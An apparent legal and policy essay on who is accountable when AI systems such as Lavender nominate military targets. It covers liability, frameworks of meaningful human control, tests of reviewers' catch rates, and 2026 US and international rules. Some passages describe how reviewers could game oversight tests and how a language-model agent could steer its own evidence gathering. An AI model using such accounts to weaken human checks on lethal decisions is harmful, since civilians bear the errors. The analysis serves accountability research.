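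The comparison with Katanga is weak. The judges used a provision that covers people who contribute to crimes by a group acting with a common purpose. Katanga was helping human fighters who meant to commit crimes. A program has no purpose, and calling it a "digital co-perpetrator", as Scharf and Bazzy do, doesn't give it one. They themselves say that AI lacks intent. Prosecutors would have to prove that the people running the campaign shared a criminal purpose, which is a far more serious accusation than carelessness with a target list.

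Even if a court accepts recklessness, an officer who believes the program is 90% accurate will think that each person it names is very probably a militant. But if he approves 60 names in a day and his check catches almost nothing, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. He can be practically certain that he has approved somebody wrongly, although he can't say whom. A commander who adopts a list of 37,000 can be more certain still. This comes close to knowing that something will happen in the ordinary course of events, so a prosecutor might try the argument even under the strict reading of Article 30.

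But this argument is too broad, because any air force that carries out thousands of strikes can be sure that it will sometimes mistake a civilian for a fighter, and not every large campaign is a crime. Accepting a 10% error rate is reckless only if the risk was unjustified, which depends on what the army could have done to reduce it. The case against the army is strong if it had the staff for three-minute reviews and chose not to carry them out. The case is weaker if each delay would have put its own soldiers in serious danger, or if analysts working without the program would have been wrong more than 10% of the time.

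Prosecutors would also have to prove that the accused was aware of the risk. Marta Bo's earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), argues that a standard based on risk would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. But she expects most cases of people working with machines would not meet even this standard, because the machine changes the conditions in which people think.

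Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use Israel's reported systems as their case study and reject the assumption that such software merely assists the person who decides. They examine how cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort both oversight and accountability. All three can make awareness harder to prove, because an officer with automation bias trusts the program, has no warning of errors that nobody has noticed, and has little time for doubt when the pace is fast. B. would find it harder than most to claim he was unaware, because he told a reporter that his check added nothing. A test based on awareness may therefore acquit an officer who trusted the machine completely while convicting one who saw the problem.

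### Commanders and states

Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order. A separate doctrine, *command responsibility*, makes them liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a standard of negligence, which is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If B. honestly believed that the people he approved were militants, he committed no crime, so his superior is not liable under this doctrine.

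Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat the software as a "digital subordinate", which a commander must prepare properly, monitor and stop when necessary. They would also treat operators, developers and procurement officers as a kind of commander. Courts have not adopted this proposal. Command responsibility requires a crime by the subordinate, and a program can't commit one any more than an honest officer can, so judges would have to change the rule. Most developers also have no power to stop or punish the soldiers who use their work.

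Charging commanders over their own decisions is simpler, especially when they expected the harm. Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander whom Israel located with an experimental tool that analysed his phone calls. Officers approved the strike despite warnings within the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. A court could judge that decision without an explanation of the algorithm. It would ask whether the people who approved the strike knew that the expected civilian deaths were clearly excessive compared with the advantage of killing him.

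A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not they use software. Someone bringing a claim over a mistaken strike must prove that the state broke a rule, for instance by not doing everything feasible to verify the target, but need not prove that any individual meant harm. Legally, there is no responsibility gap here, but enforcement is weak because courts in one country seldom hear claims over another country's military operations, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. States sometimes pay without a judgment. The United States called its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade an accident but still paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

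### One strike, from the pilot to the state

In a hypothetical case, a program gives a rescue worker a score of 82. The threshold was 85 until last week, when a colonel lowered it to 80 because targets were running short. A lieutenant listens to a recording, hears a man's voice and approves the name within 20 seconds. A major looks at the estimate of civilian harm and orders the strike, and a pilot bombs the man's house and kills him. None of them read his file, which listed the rescue service as his employer and would have taken three minutes to read.

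| Who | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Knew that the man was a civilian | Very poor, as he had no reason to doubt the order |
| Lieutenant | Knew that the man was a civilian or, in some courts, saw an unjustified risk and took it | Poor under the Rome Statute, better where recklessness is enough |
| Major | The same, or that the lieutenant committed a crime which the major should have prevented or punished | Poor if both men trusted the program |
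| Colonel | Knew that the new threshold and the short checks would lead to attacks on civilians | The best of the criminal cases, but still difficult |
| Developer | Knowingly helped a group that was committing crimes | Very poor, unless he hid bad test results from people he knew to be committing crimes |
| State | Did not do everything feasible to verify the target | Good, if a court can hear the claim |

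The lieutenant's responsibility depends on what he knew and what his orders were. If he read the file, understood that the man was a rescue worker and approved him anyway, prosecutors could argue that he intended to attack a civilian. If the colonel had ordered a full review and the lieutenant skipped it to finish early, most of the moral blame shifts from the colonel to him. If the colonel had told him not to open files, the lieutenant is still partly to blame for going along with it, but the colonel is much more to blame. If the file had falsely described the man as a fighter and nobody had reason to doubt it, whoever wrote the entry may be the only person to blame.

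All of this depends on records. Investigators would need to know when the colonel changed the threshold and what he had read about its effects, what the lieutenant's screen displayed, and whether the lieutenant opened the file. They would also need the version of the program used that day. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since the strike, experts may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. An army that deletes old versions and doesn't log its officers' checks makes it harder to convict a guilty officer and harder for an innocent one to show that he did his job.

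## What would count as real human judgement

Nobody can tell from logs whether an officer did his job unless somebody has first defined the job. Writers on meaningful human control have proposed definitions since 2013, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind. They disagree about how much the person in control must know, how much time he needs, and whether he has to be the one who approves the strike.

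### Working back from weapons already in use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from ordinary warfare. They thought states were unlikely to adopt a definition that outlawed weapons in uncontroversial use, so they looked at how soldiers, pilots and ship commanders control their weapons today. They found three elements in common:

1. The people operating the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about using it.
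2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the operators have had proper training, so that the operators can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre's example of someone without control is a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control because he uses what he knows to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate.

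Horowitz and Scharre were responding partly to a stricter list from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group. In 2014 ICRAC demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without full awareness since the catapult was invented, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

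That is a good answer on awareness and on calling off attacks. They do not argue separately against ICRAC's demand for time, though their pilot would not meet it. A definition that has to cover air combat can't require minutes of thought, but an army can still require that when there is no hurry.

Horowitz and Scharre let operators rely on decisions that other people have made, provided this does not become "blind trust". Responsibility for those decisions stays with the people who made them. This works better for a pilot whose colleagues have studied the target than for an officer who relies on a program. Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether control should apply to each attack, to the rules of engagement or to the weapon's design, so someone who thinks control lies with senior commanders could accept all three of their elements of meaningful human control.

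### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its definition of such control from the philosophy of free will. According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help a person in the street, yet be unable to do it. In that case, the process behind their behaviour isn't responding to a reason they accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines, and reach two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

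The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. It must do so reliably, meaning it would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. For example, if children were at the target, the system would detect them and the plan would change.

A system can give correct answers without meeting this condition. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new ones correctly. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it was only detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A change of address could mislead a program like Lavender in the same way once most of the population has fled.

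The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They can have this understanding well before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but the driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

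Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation of well-meaning people could fail this condition. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, because they have had too little training with it. Nobody both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for its use, as tracing requires. The same could happen if a data scientist knew that a list of suspects included rescue workers but the officer approving the names did not.

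These conditions are better suited to judging a whole targeting system than one officer's approval. Tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, so a commander could meet the condition even if his officer approved names without reading them. The reasons a system tracks can also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, so they call control necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. On their account, Israel's campaign could have been under human control even if the officer B. decided nothing.

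### Control that varies with the weapon and the setting

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini turn their three purposes for human control into three roles that people must fill for control to be meaningful: the *fail-safe actor*, the *accountability attractor* and the *moral agency enactor*.

How much human control is needed depends on the weapon and the setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose "if-then" rules based on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. For example, if a system only shoots down incoming shells and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then a person need only supervise it and be able to override it.

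Under their default rule, a person must select the target or choose among targets that a program suggests (Levels 1 and 2 on Sharkey's scale). Approving a target that a program has selected (Level 3) is acceptable only if states have agreed on an exception. In *Filling the Empty Box*, a shorter article, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose one such exception for targets planned in advance. They argue that people have already made the targeting decision at the planning stage, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.

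If a program supplied a listed man's name and nobody examined it, no person has made the decision that the operator is confirming, even though a strike on the man's home may look like that kind of planned attack. The reasoning behind the exception therefore doesn't cover B.'s approvals. Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat learned decision-making as a reason for more human control, because it can make a system less predictable.

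An armed force may choose stricter control for itself, as the Royal Air Force did with Brimstone, a British missile. One version searched for targets on its own inside an area that an operator had marked. This did not comply with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

Amoroso and Tamburrini add that operators need training in the system's limits, information they can understand, and an explanation of why the machine suggests a target, though the explanation helps only if they can check it.

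### Five questions about one approval

More recent proposals focus more on the reviewer's state of mind. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines earlier work into five parts: awareness, the choice of weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability. Awareness can fail because people do not understand the system, trust it too much or know too little about the situation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes "meaningful human deliberation" as a precondition for control. This is the capacity to critically assess and compare a system's suggestions, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits.

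For a single approval, the proposals come down to five questions:

1. Did the person have evidence from outside the system?
2. Did they understand the system's typical errors?
3. Did they have enough time?
4. Did they have real power to refuse, without a penalty for using it?
5. Did they judge this particular case?

The table gives each proposal's answer. "Implied" means that a requirement points in that direction without stating it.

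| Proposal | Outside evidence | Typical errors | Time | Power to refuse | This case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Implied | No | No | Implied | Yes |
| ICRAC (2014) | Implied | No | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No | Yes | No | Implied | Left open |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | Yes, for one person in the chain | No | Implied | No |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Implied | Yes | Implied | Implied | Yes, by default |
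| *Red Lines and Grey Zones* | No | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes |

None of these proposals explicitly requires evidence from outside the system. Article 36 and ICRAC want people to know about the target area, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want them to understand the situation, but the program could supply all of that information. This matters because a wrong nomination may look consistent on the screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which isn't specifically about weapons, argues that people cannot reliably catch an AI system's errors by reviewing only its outputs. A survey of AI in intelligence work, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), cites a test in which expert reviewers accepted deceptive reports on cyber threats as often as authentic ones, though the sample was only ten, so this is weak evidence.

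*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) comes closer to requiring outside evidence. It urges designers to identify what a judgement should be checked against, establish how reliable the checking and correction are, and specify who may act on the findings. When an algorithm nominates a target, the judgement might be checked against an informant's report or a recent picture of the building.

The proposals also don't address penalties for refusing. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in emergency medicine, participants raised similar concerns about their authority and legal liability, and the study suggests that institutions define both in clear policies. An army could promise that nobody will lose a promotion for refusing a nomination in good faith. The refusal also has to take effect. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that a doctor who disputes an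 AI system's diagnosis must be able to change it, and that the change must stand. Likewise, an officer would have little power if the army could send a name he rejected to a colleague more willing to approve it.

Newer software may make outside evidence harder to obtain. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, which can plan their own steps and operate other tools. In the paper's example, a commander asks an agent which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer. Such an agent can also direct other sensors to collect more data without consulting anyone. The commander may then treat the new pictures as corroboration, even though the agent chose where to look and how to interpret the results.

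Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, because human judgement has too little effect in the parts of the process where the agents work. She acknowledges that how far armies have got with them is unclear. Her objection applies less directly to Lavender, which reportedly scored people but did not direct its own search for evidence. An officer with enough time could still have looked elsewhere for evidence.

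### Two accounts of Lavender's reviewers

By B.'s own account, his 20-second check falls short on outside evidence, time and judgement of the individual case. The recording he listened to may have been independent of the program's score, but it could only indicate the target's sex. He does better on knowing the typical errors, because he could describe the most common one, a borrowed phone, though his check could not catch it. He could refuse a name, and the officers' published accounts describe pressure to find more targets but not punishment for refusing.

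The proposals differ on whether this check is enough. By Horowitz and Scharre's criteria, B. did not make an informed decision. He resembles the person in the room with the light bulb, except that he pressed the button only if he also heard a man speaking. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would forbid the arrangement. A commander who understood the error rate and accepted responsibility for the results might still meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

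The longer vetting that the Washington Post described covers several procedures. The most thorough is described in an article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an international association of Jewish lawyers. According to the article, the army uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage. Later stages include corroboration, oversight and a review by legal advisers, who verify both the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. If analysts followed this procedure and had up to five hours for a difficult case, they could meet all five requirements. But the article describes the rules and is not evidence of what reviewers did in late 2023.

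A three-minute review might be adequate if the file held a good informant's report, because an analyst could read it and check that it described the right man. An analyst with five hours but only the program's own data might become more confident without being better informed. The two accounts of Lavender therefore differ partly in how much corroboration they describe, and not only in whether a review took 20 seconds or three minutes.

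Even with the longer vetting, a commander can't allow for a program's typical errors if the reports he receives don't indicate which findings came from an algorithm. Reviewers' power to refuse seems more real, since Mimran says they sent some recommendations back, but he doesn't say how many.

### Measuring how many errors people catch

The survey of AI in intelligence work calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" safeguard in its field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on overseeing AI relies mostly on artificial tasks and theoretical arguments, and that little of it examines how people oversee AI at work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that oversight is effective only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them and the available interventions work. An army could test these three conditions on its own reviewers.

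The most useful figure is the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a program makes 1,000 nominations and 100 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 5% of the errors approve 95 wrong targets, while reviewers who catch 80% approve 20. If they refuse no correct nominations, 9.5% of the approved targets are wrong in the first case and 2.2% in the second.

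Staff can't calculate the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch from real operations, because they don't know which nominations were wrong. They could instead plant false files among the real ones, with a safeguard to stop any planted target from reaching a pilot. If reviewers catch none of 50 planted files, their true catch rate is probably below 6%, because reviewers who catch 6% of errors would have only about a 4.5% chance of missing all 50 (0.94^50).

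Smaller tests give much less precise estimates. Reviewers who catch none of ten planted files could have a true catch rate of up to about 26%, by the same standard. If they catch 40 of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%, so they would miss between about 10 and 34 of the original 100 errors.

The planted mistakes must resemble real ones. Suppose half of the 50 false files describe women and the other half describe men who borrowed a militant's phone. An officer who listens only for a male voice would catch all 25 women and none of the 25 men. His overall catch rate would be 50%, but he would miss every example of the error that B. called the most common. The army should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of mistake, including old records like the one that reportedly listed the school in Minab as a military building.

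Planting 50 false files also raises the share of wrong nominations from 10% to about 14% (150 of 1,050), or from 1% to nearly 6% if the program is 99% accurate. People search harder when errors are more common, so the test may make reviewers look better than they normally are. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a related point about planted sabotage in AI research, where a controlled experiment does not quite measure the oversight achieved in real work. An army could reduce the problem by planting a few files every week all year, which might also keep reviewers alert.

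Staff could also test for tracking by preparing 50 pairs of files that are identical except for one important fact, such as whether the man works for the rescue service, and giving the two versions to different reviewers. If the reviewers approve 48 of the ordinary files and 47 of the altered ones, the man's job has almost no effect on their decisions. This would be a better test of whether people judge each case than timing their reviews.

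Refusal rates are easier to collect, and a very low rate is informative. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers refuse only five, they can't have caught more than 5% of the errors. A high rate is much less informative, because someone who refuses 80 nominations at random will catch about eight errors, while a skilled reviewer might catch 80 with the same number of refusals.

### How many cases a staff can judge

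An army can estimate in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time. Twenty-five analysts working eight-hour shifts have 200 hours between them, enough to spend two hours on each of 100 nominations or 12 minutes on each of 1,000. If breaks and meetings take up a quarter of the shift, the 12 minutes falls to nine. If two analysts must also examine every file separately, each has four and a half minutes.

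If a proper review takes an hour, the 25 analysts can handle at most 200 nominations a day. When the program produces 1,000 in a day, the army needs another 100 analysts or must leave 800 nominations waiting. Shortening the reviews would clear the queue, but the number of nominations would then determine how carefully people check each one.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgement as something a person can use up. It says that someone whose judgement is running low should take on fewer decisions or rest, and that a nap is sometimes the sound operational choice. A commander might also let an autonomous system handle incoming missiles and drones to save her attention for decisions that need it more.

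The analysts could spend more time on the difficult nominations. If they have 200 hours for 1,000 nominations, spending five minutes on each of 900 routine ones leaves 75 minutes for each of the other 100. This helps only if they can recognise the difficult cases. If they rely on the program's confidence scores, they will spend the least time on the mistakes with the highest scores.

Two programs with nearly the same average accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. The systems were not choosing military targets, but an army that compared two targeting programs by accuracy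 alone might hire too few reviewers.

### How people could pass the tests without judging

Refusal rates are more useful as a warning sign than as a target, because officers can adjust their rates once their careers depend on them. If the army expects officers to refuse at least 5% of nominations, an officer can reject the 50 lowest-scored nominations in every 1,000 without opening a file. His judgement then looks independent on record, even though he has followed the program's ranking.

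Catch rates are harder to fake, but someone who refuses everything will catch every planted error, so the test should also include files that staff have confirmed to be correct. Suppose each reviewer receives 50 false files and 50 correct ones. A good reviewer might refuse 40 of the false files and 5 of the correct ones, while someone guessing might refuse 40 of each. The army also has to keep the planted files secret and vary them, since reviewers will soon learn to recognise a name or format that appears only in tests.

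Officers can meet a minimum review time just by waiting. If the "approve" button stays locked for ten minutes, a tired officer can look out of the window until it unlocks. The army could record which documents he opens, but he can click through those without reading them. Limiting the number of target nominations per shift is better, because it gives officers time to think without treating the time spent as proof that they did.

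The hardest objection is that no test can show that a person deliberated. *Deciding with AI Systems*, a post on the Lieber Institute's law blog at West Point, argues that the law of war assumes an idealised decision-maker who is rational, free of emotion and bias, and aware enough of what the technology produces. Real officers do not match that description, and nobody can observe their reasoning directly.

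How much an analyst needs to deliberate depends on what she is there to do. If her job is only to stop mistaken strikes, rejecting a high share of the wrong names is good evidence that she is succeeding, even if she decides by habit built from experience. If she must also consider whether to spare people the army may lawfully kill, that evidence isn't enough, because she could reject 80% of the wrong names and still approve the correct ones without thinking about them.

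Written reasons would help a little. Before seeing the program's score, the officer could write a sentence on why this person is a lawful target and whether there is any reason to hold back. If 400 of his 500 sentences are identical, he is probably not judging each case. Varied sentences would be weaker evidence that he is, since he could have asked a chatbot to write them.

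## What laws, treaties and military rules ask of the person who approves

An army can choose to test its reviewers, but a rule could also require it to make them check each target properly. One way to compare existing and proposed rules is to apply them to the check B. described, in which he listened for a man's voice for about 20 seconds and then approved a name from Lavender. The duty to verify targets in Article 57 may already make such a check unlawful, but it doesn't specify how long a check must take or what evidence it must use. Of several newer texts that deal directly with military AI, only a bill in the US House of Representatives would clearly require a second source for each target, and B.'s check might have met that requirement.

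### The Pentagon's directive on weapons

Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy of the US Department of Defense. The armed forces must follow it, but the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without asking Congress. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to a Pentagon news report, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

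Lavender is not a weapon, so the directive would not directly govern an American equivalent. The bomb later dropped may count as a semi-autonomous weapon, and if so, the person who authorises its use must do so with "appropriate care". Because that phrase sets no minimum review time and no standard of evidence, the commander could argue that relying on a subordinate's approval was enough. For the same reason, the directive would not forbid a 20-second check of a nomination.

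Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told Breaking Defense and other outlets that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Another official recently went further, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon. B. was also in the loop, so the claim would not settle much even if it were accurate.

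President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields.

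The memorandum is broader than the directive and applies to AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies, including software that only recommends targets. It requires these systems to be lawful, reliable and controllable, but defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A reviewer who can reject a name has that ability even if he never opens a file. The section on accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and nothing in the memorandum requires anyone to verify a target.

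### Two international texts that mention automation bias

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that dozens of other states have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and calls for training so that people who use military AI, or approve its use, understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias.

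The declaration describes B.'s job better than the directive does, but it has no legal force and would not rule out his check. An army could train its officers well on automation bias and still expect them to approve a name in 20 seconds. Training may also not be the best remedy, since it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's flight experiment.

The other text is a draft by a group of government experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its May 2025 version would require measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. Because B. approved each name, they would not protect the people on his list, even though the bias may matter most when a person approves targets passively.

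Talks on autonomous weapons continued in Geneva in autumn 2026, according to Fruet (2026) in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*. The convention's Review Conference then met from 16 to 20 November to consider what could form the basis of a future agreement, as Travers (2026) explained in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. The Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

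The most detailed account is the Guardian's, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The talks broke down on 21 November after an all-night session. Because the convention works by consensus, the majority had to accept a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The Guardian blames Russian objections for the collapse, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States.

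A binding treaty might not have helped the people on a list like Lavender's. If it banned weapons that attack without human approval but did not regulate decision-support systems, an army could comply by adding someone to click "approve". The treaty would still prevent some attacks that no person had authorised, but it might also create more jobs like B.'s unless it specified what the approver has to do.

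### A House bill that would require a second source

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* comes closest to doing that. Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 16 July with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, a few months after the strike on the school in Minab drew attention to AI in targeting. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) quotes a supporter who named "rubber-stamp approvals" as one way such systems fail.

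The bill would make the Pentagon identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". It would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses. On its own, this requirement would allow a person to approve a name without examining it, because the "or" makes approval alone sufficient.

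But for five years after the bill became law, a commander or operator would also have to verify every target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes this as a non-AI source, but the bill's wording is less strict. A report that a chatbot drafted and an analyst lightly edited could qualify, because it is not *exclusively* the work of AI. The restriction on AI can also be read as applying only to "data", in which case a second AI program might count as a "secondary source".

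B. used a phone recording for his check, which isn't generated by AI, so whether he broke this rule would depend on what "verifies" means. A strict reader would say that a man's voice shows only that a man has the phone, not that he is a militant. A lenient reader might accept the check because B. had consulted a second source and it had not contradicted the program.

If Maven recommended the school in Minab because of outdated military records, an officer could have checked the recommendation against those same records. Because people had compiled them, he would have complied with the bill and still repeated the mistake. Requiring evidence that the nominating system neither used nor selected would solve much of this problem. A current map or a recent satellite picture would then count, but the record behind the recommendation would not.

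The bill probably covers software that only recommends targets, but this isn't certain. Its operative text refers to AI-enabled systems in general, without defining them, while its heading refers to AI-enabled *weapons* systems, which might exclude such software. The bill exempts missile defence, where a check could come too late. It sets no minimum time for checking other targets, so a quick check, such as a look at a current map, would be lawful if it really verified the target.

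The duty would apply in addition to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation", so the Pentagon could not remove it by rewriting the directive. The Pentagon would also have to report within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The report would give Congress some evidence of how much checking hinders military operations, but it would not show how many of the prevented strikes would have been mistakes.

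The bill went to the House Armed Services Committee. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. According to Axios, the most likely route for any such measure is the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

### What the other American proposals would change

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of that defence bill on 10 June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would write into law the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS reports that the requirement would also apply when the military uses AI to plan attacks, which would cover at least some decision support. But the text does not specify what that judgement should involve, so a prosecutor or inspector who thought 20 seconds inadequate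 would still have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

The draft would be more useful for investigating a strike afterwards. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, so investigators could learn why a program had chosen a man and when someone had lowered the threshold. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If near misses included wrong nominations that reviewers refused, the database would record the errors people catch as well as those they miss. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work against enemies who adapt to them, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

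Another provision would require the Pentagon to assess how using AI affects the skills troops need. Reviewers who no longer build target files could get out of practice, as the Patriot crews did.

On 5 June the House committee approved a version that tells the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous systems and military AI, but leaves more of the detail to the department. If the update extended the directive to AI used in planning and target selection, it would cover target nominations for the first time. B.'s check would then be subject to the duty of appropriate care, but the Pentagon would still decide what that meant. By the summer neither version had become law, and the full Senate had not yet voted on its own.

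Several separate Senate bills are less relevant to nominations than their titles suggest:

- The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Kelly, sets requirements for human judgement when autonomous weapons use force. B.'s arrangement was not an autonomous weapon. The Senate committee has taken large parts of a related Kelly bill into its draft.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow autonomous lethal force only with strict human oversight and a written waiver from the Secretary of Defense, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). A strike that an officer has approved would probably need no waiver.
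- Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers semi-autonomous weapons too. PolicyRisk's *HALO Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill, says that people would have to be able to reject or challenge an AI system's recommendations. B. could already reject a name, so his difficulty was that he had no good evidence for doing so.

Representative Yassamin Ansari's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed for the House defence bill, might reveal more about approvals, though it would not regulate them. It would require a report on AI in the strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June, including false positives and their consequences. The report would also have to state whether any system selected targets without "direct, real-time intervention, oversight, or confirmation" by a member of the armed forces. A click would count as confirmation, so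 the Pentagon could truthfully answer no even if every approval had been passive.

### Britain

British policy, like the American directive, lets the amount of human involvement depend on the circumstances. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A ministry could argue that the context made 20-second checks appropriate.

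The question has become more practical since the government announced a "digital targeting web" in 2025, meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, a critical article from the British charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control over Britain's targeting plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without records of whom its strikes have harmed, the ministry can't work out how many mistakes its reviewers missed, so it has little basis for deciding what level of human involvement a given context requires.

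### What AI companies can refuse

A model's supplier could in principle impose stricter rules than the government. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model reportedly runs inside Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", and Anthropic sued.

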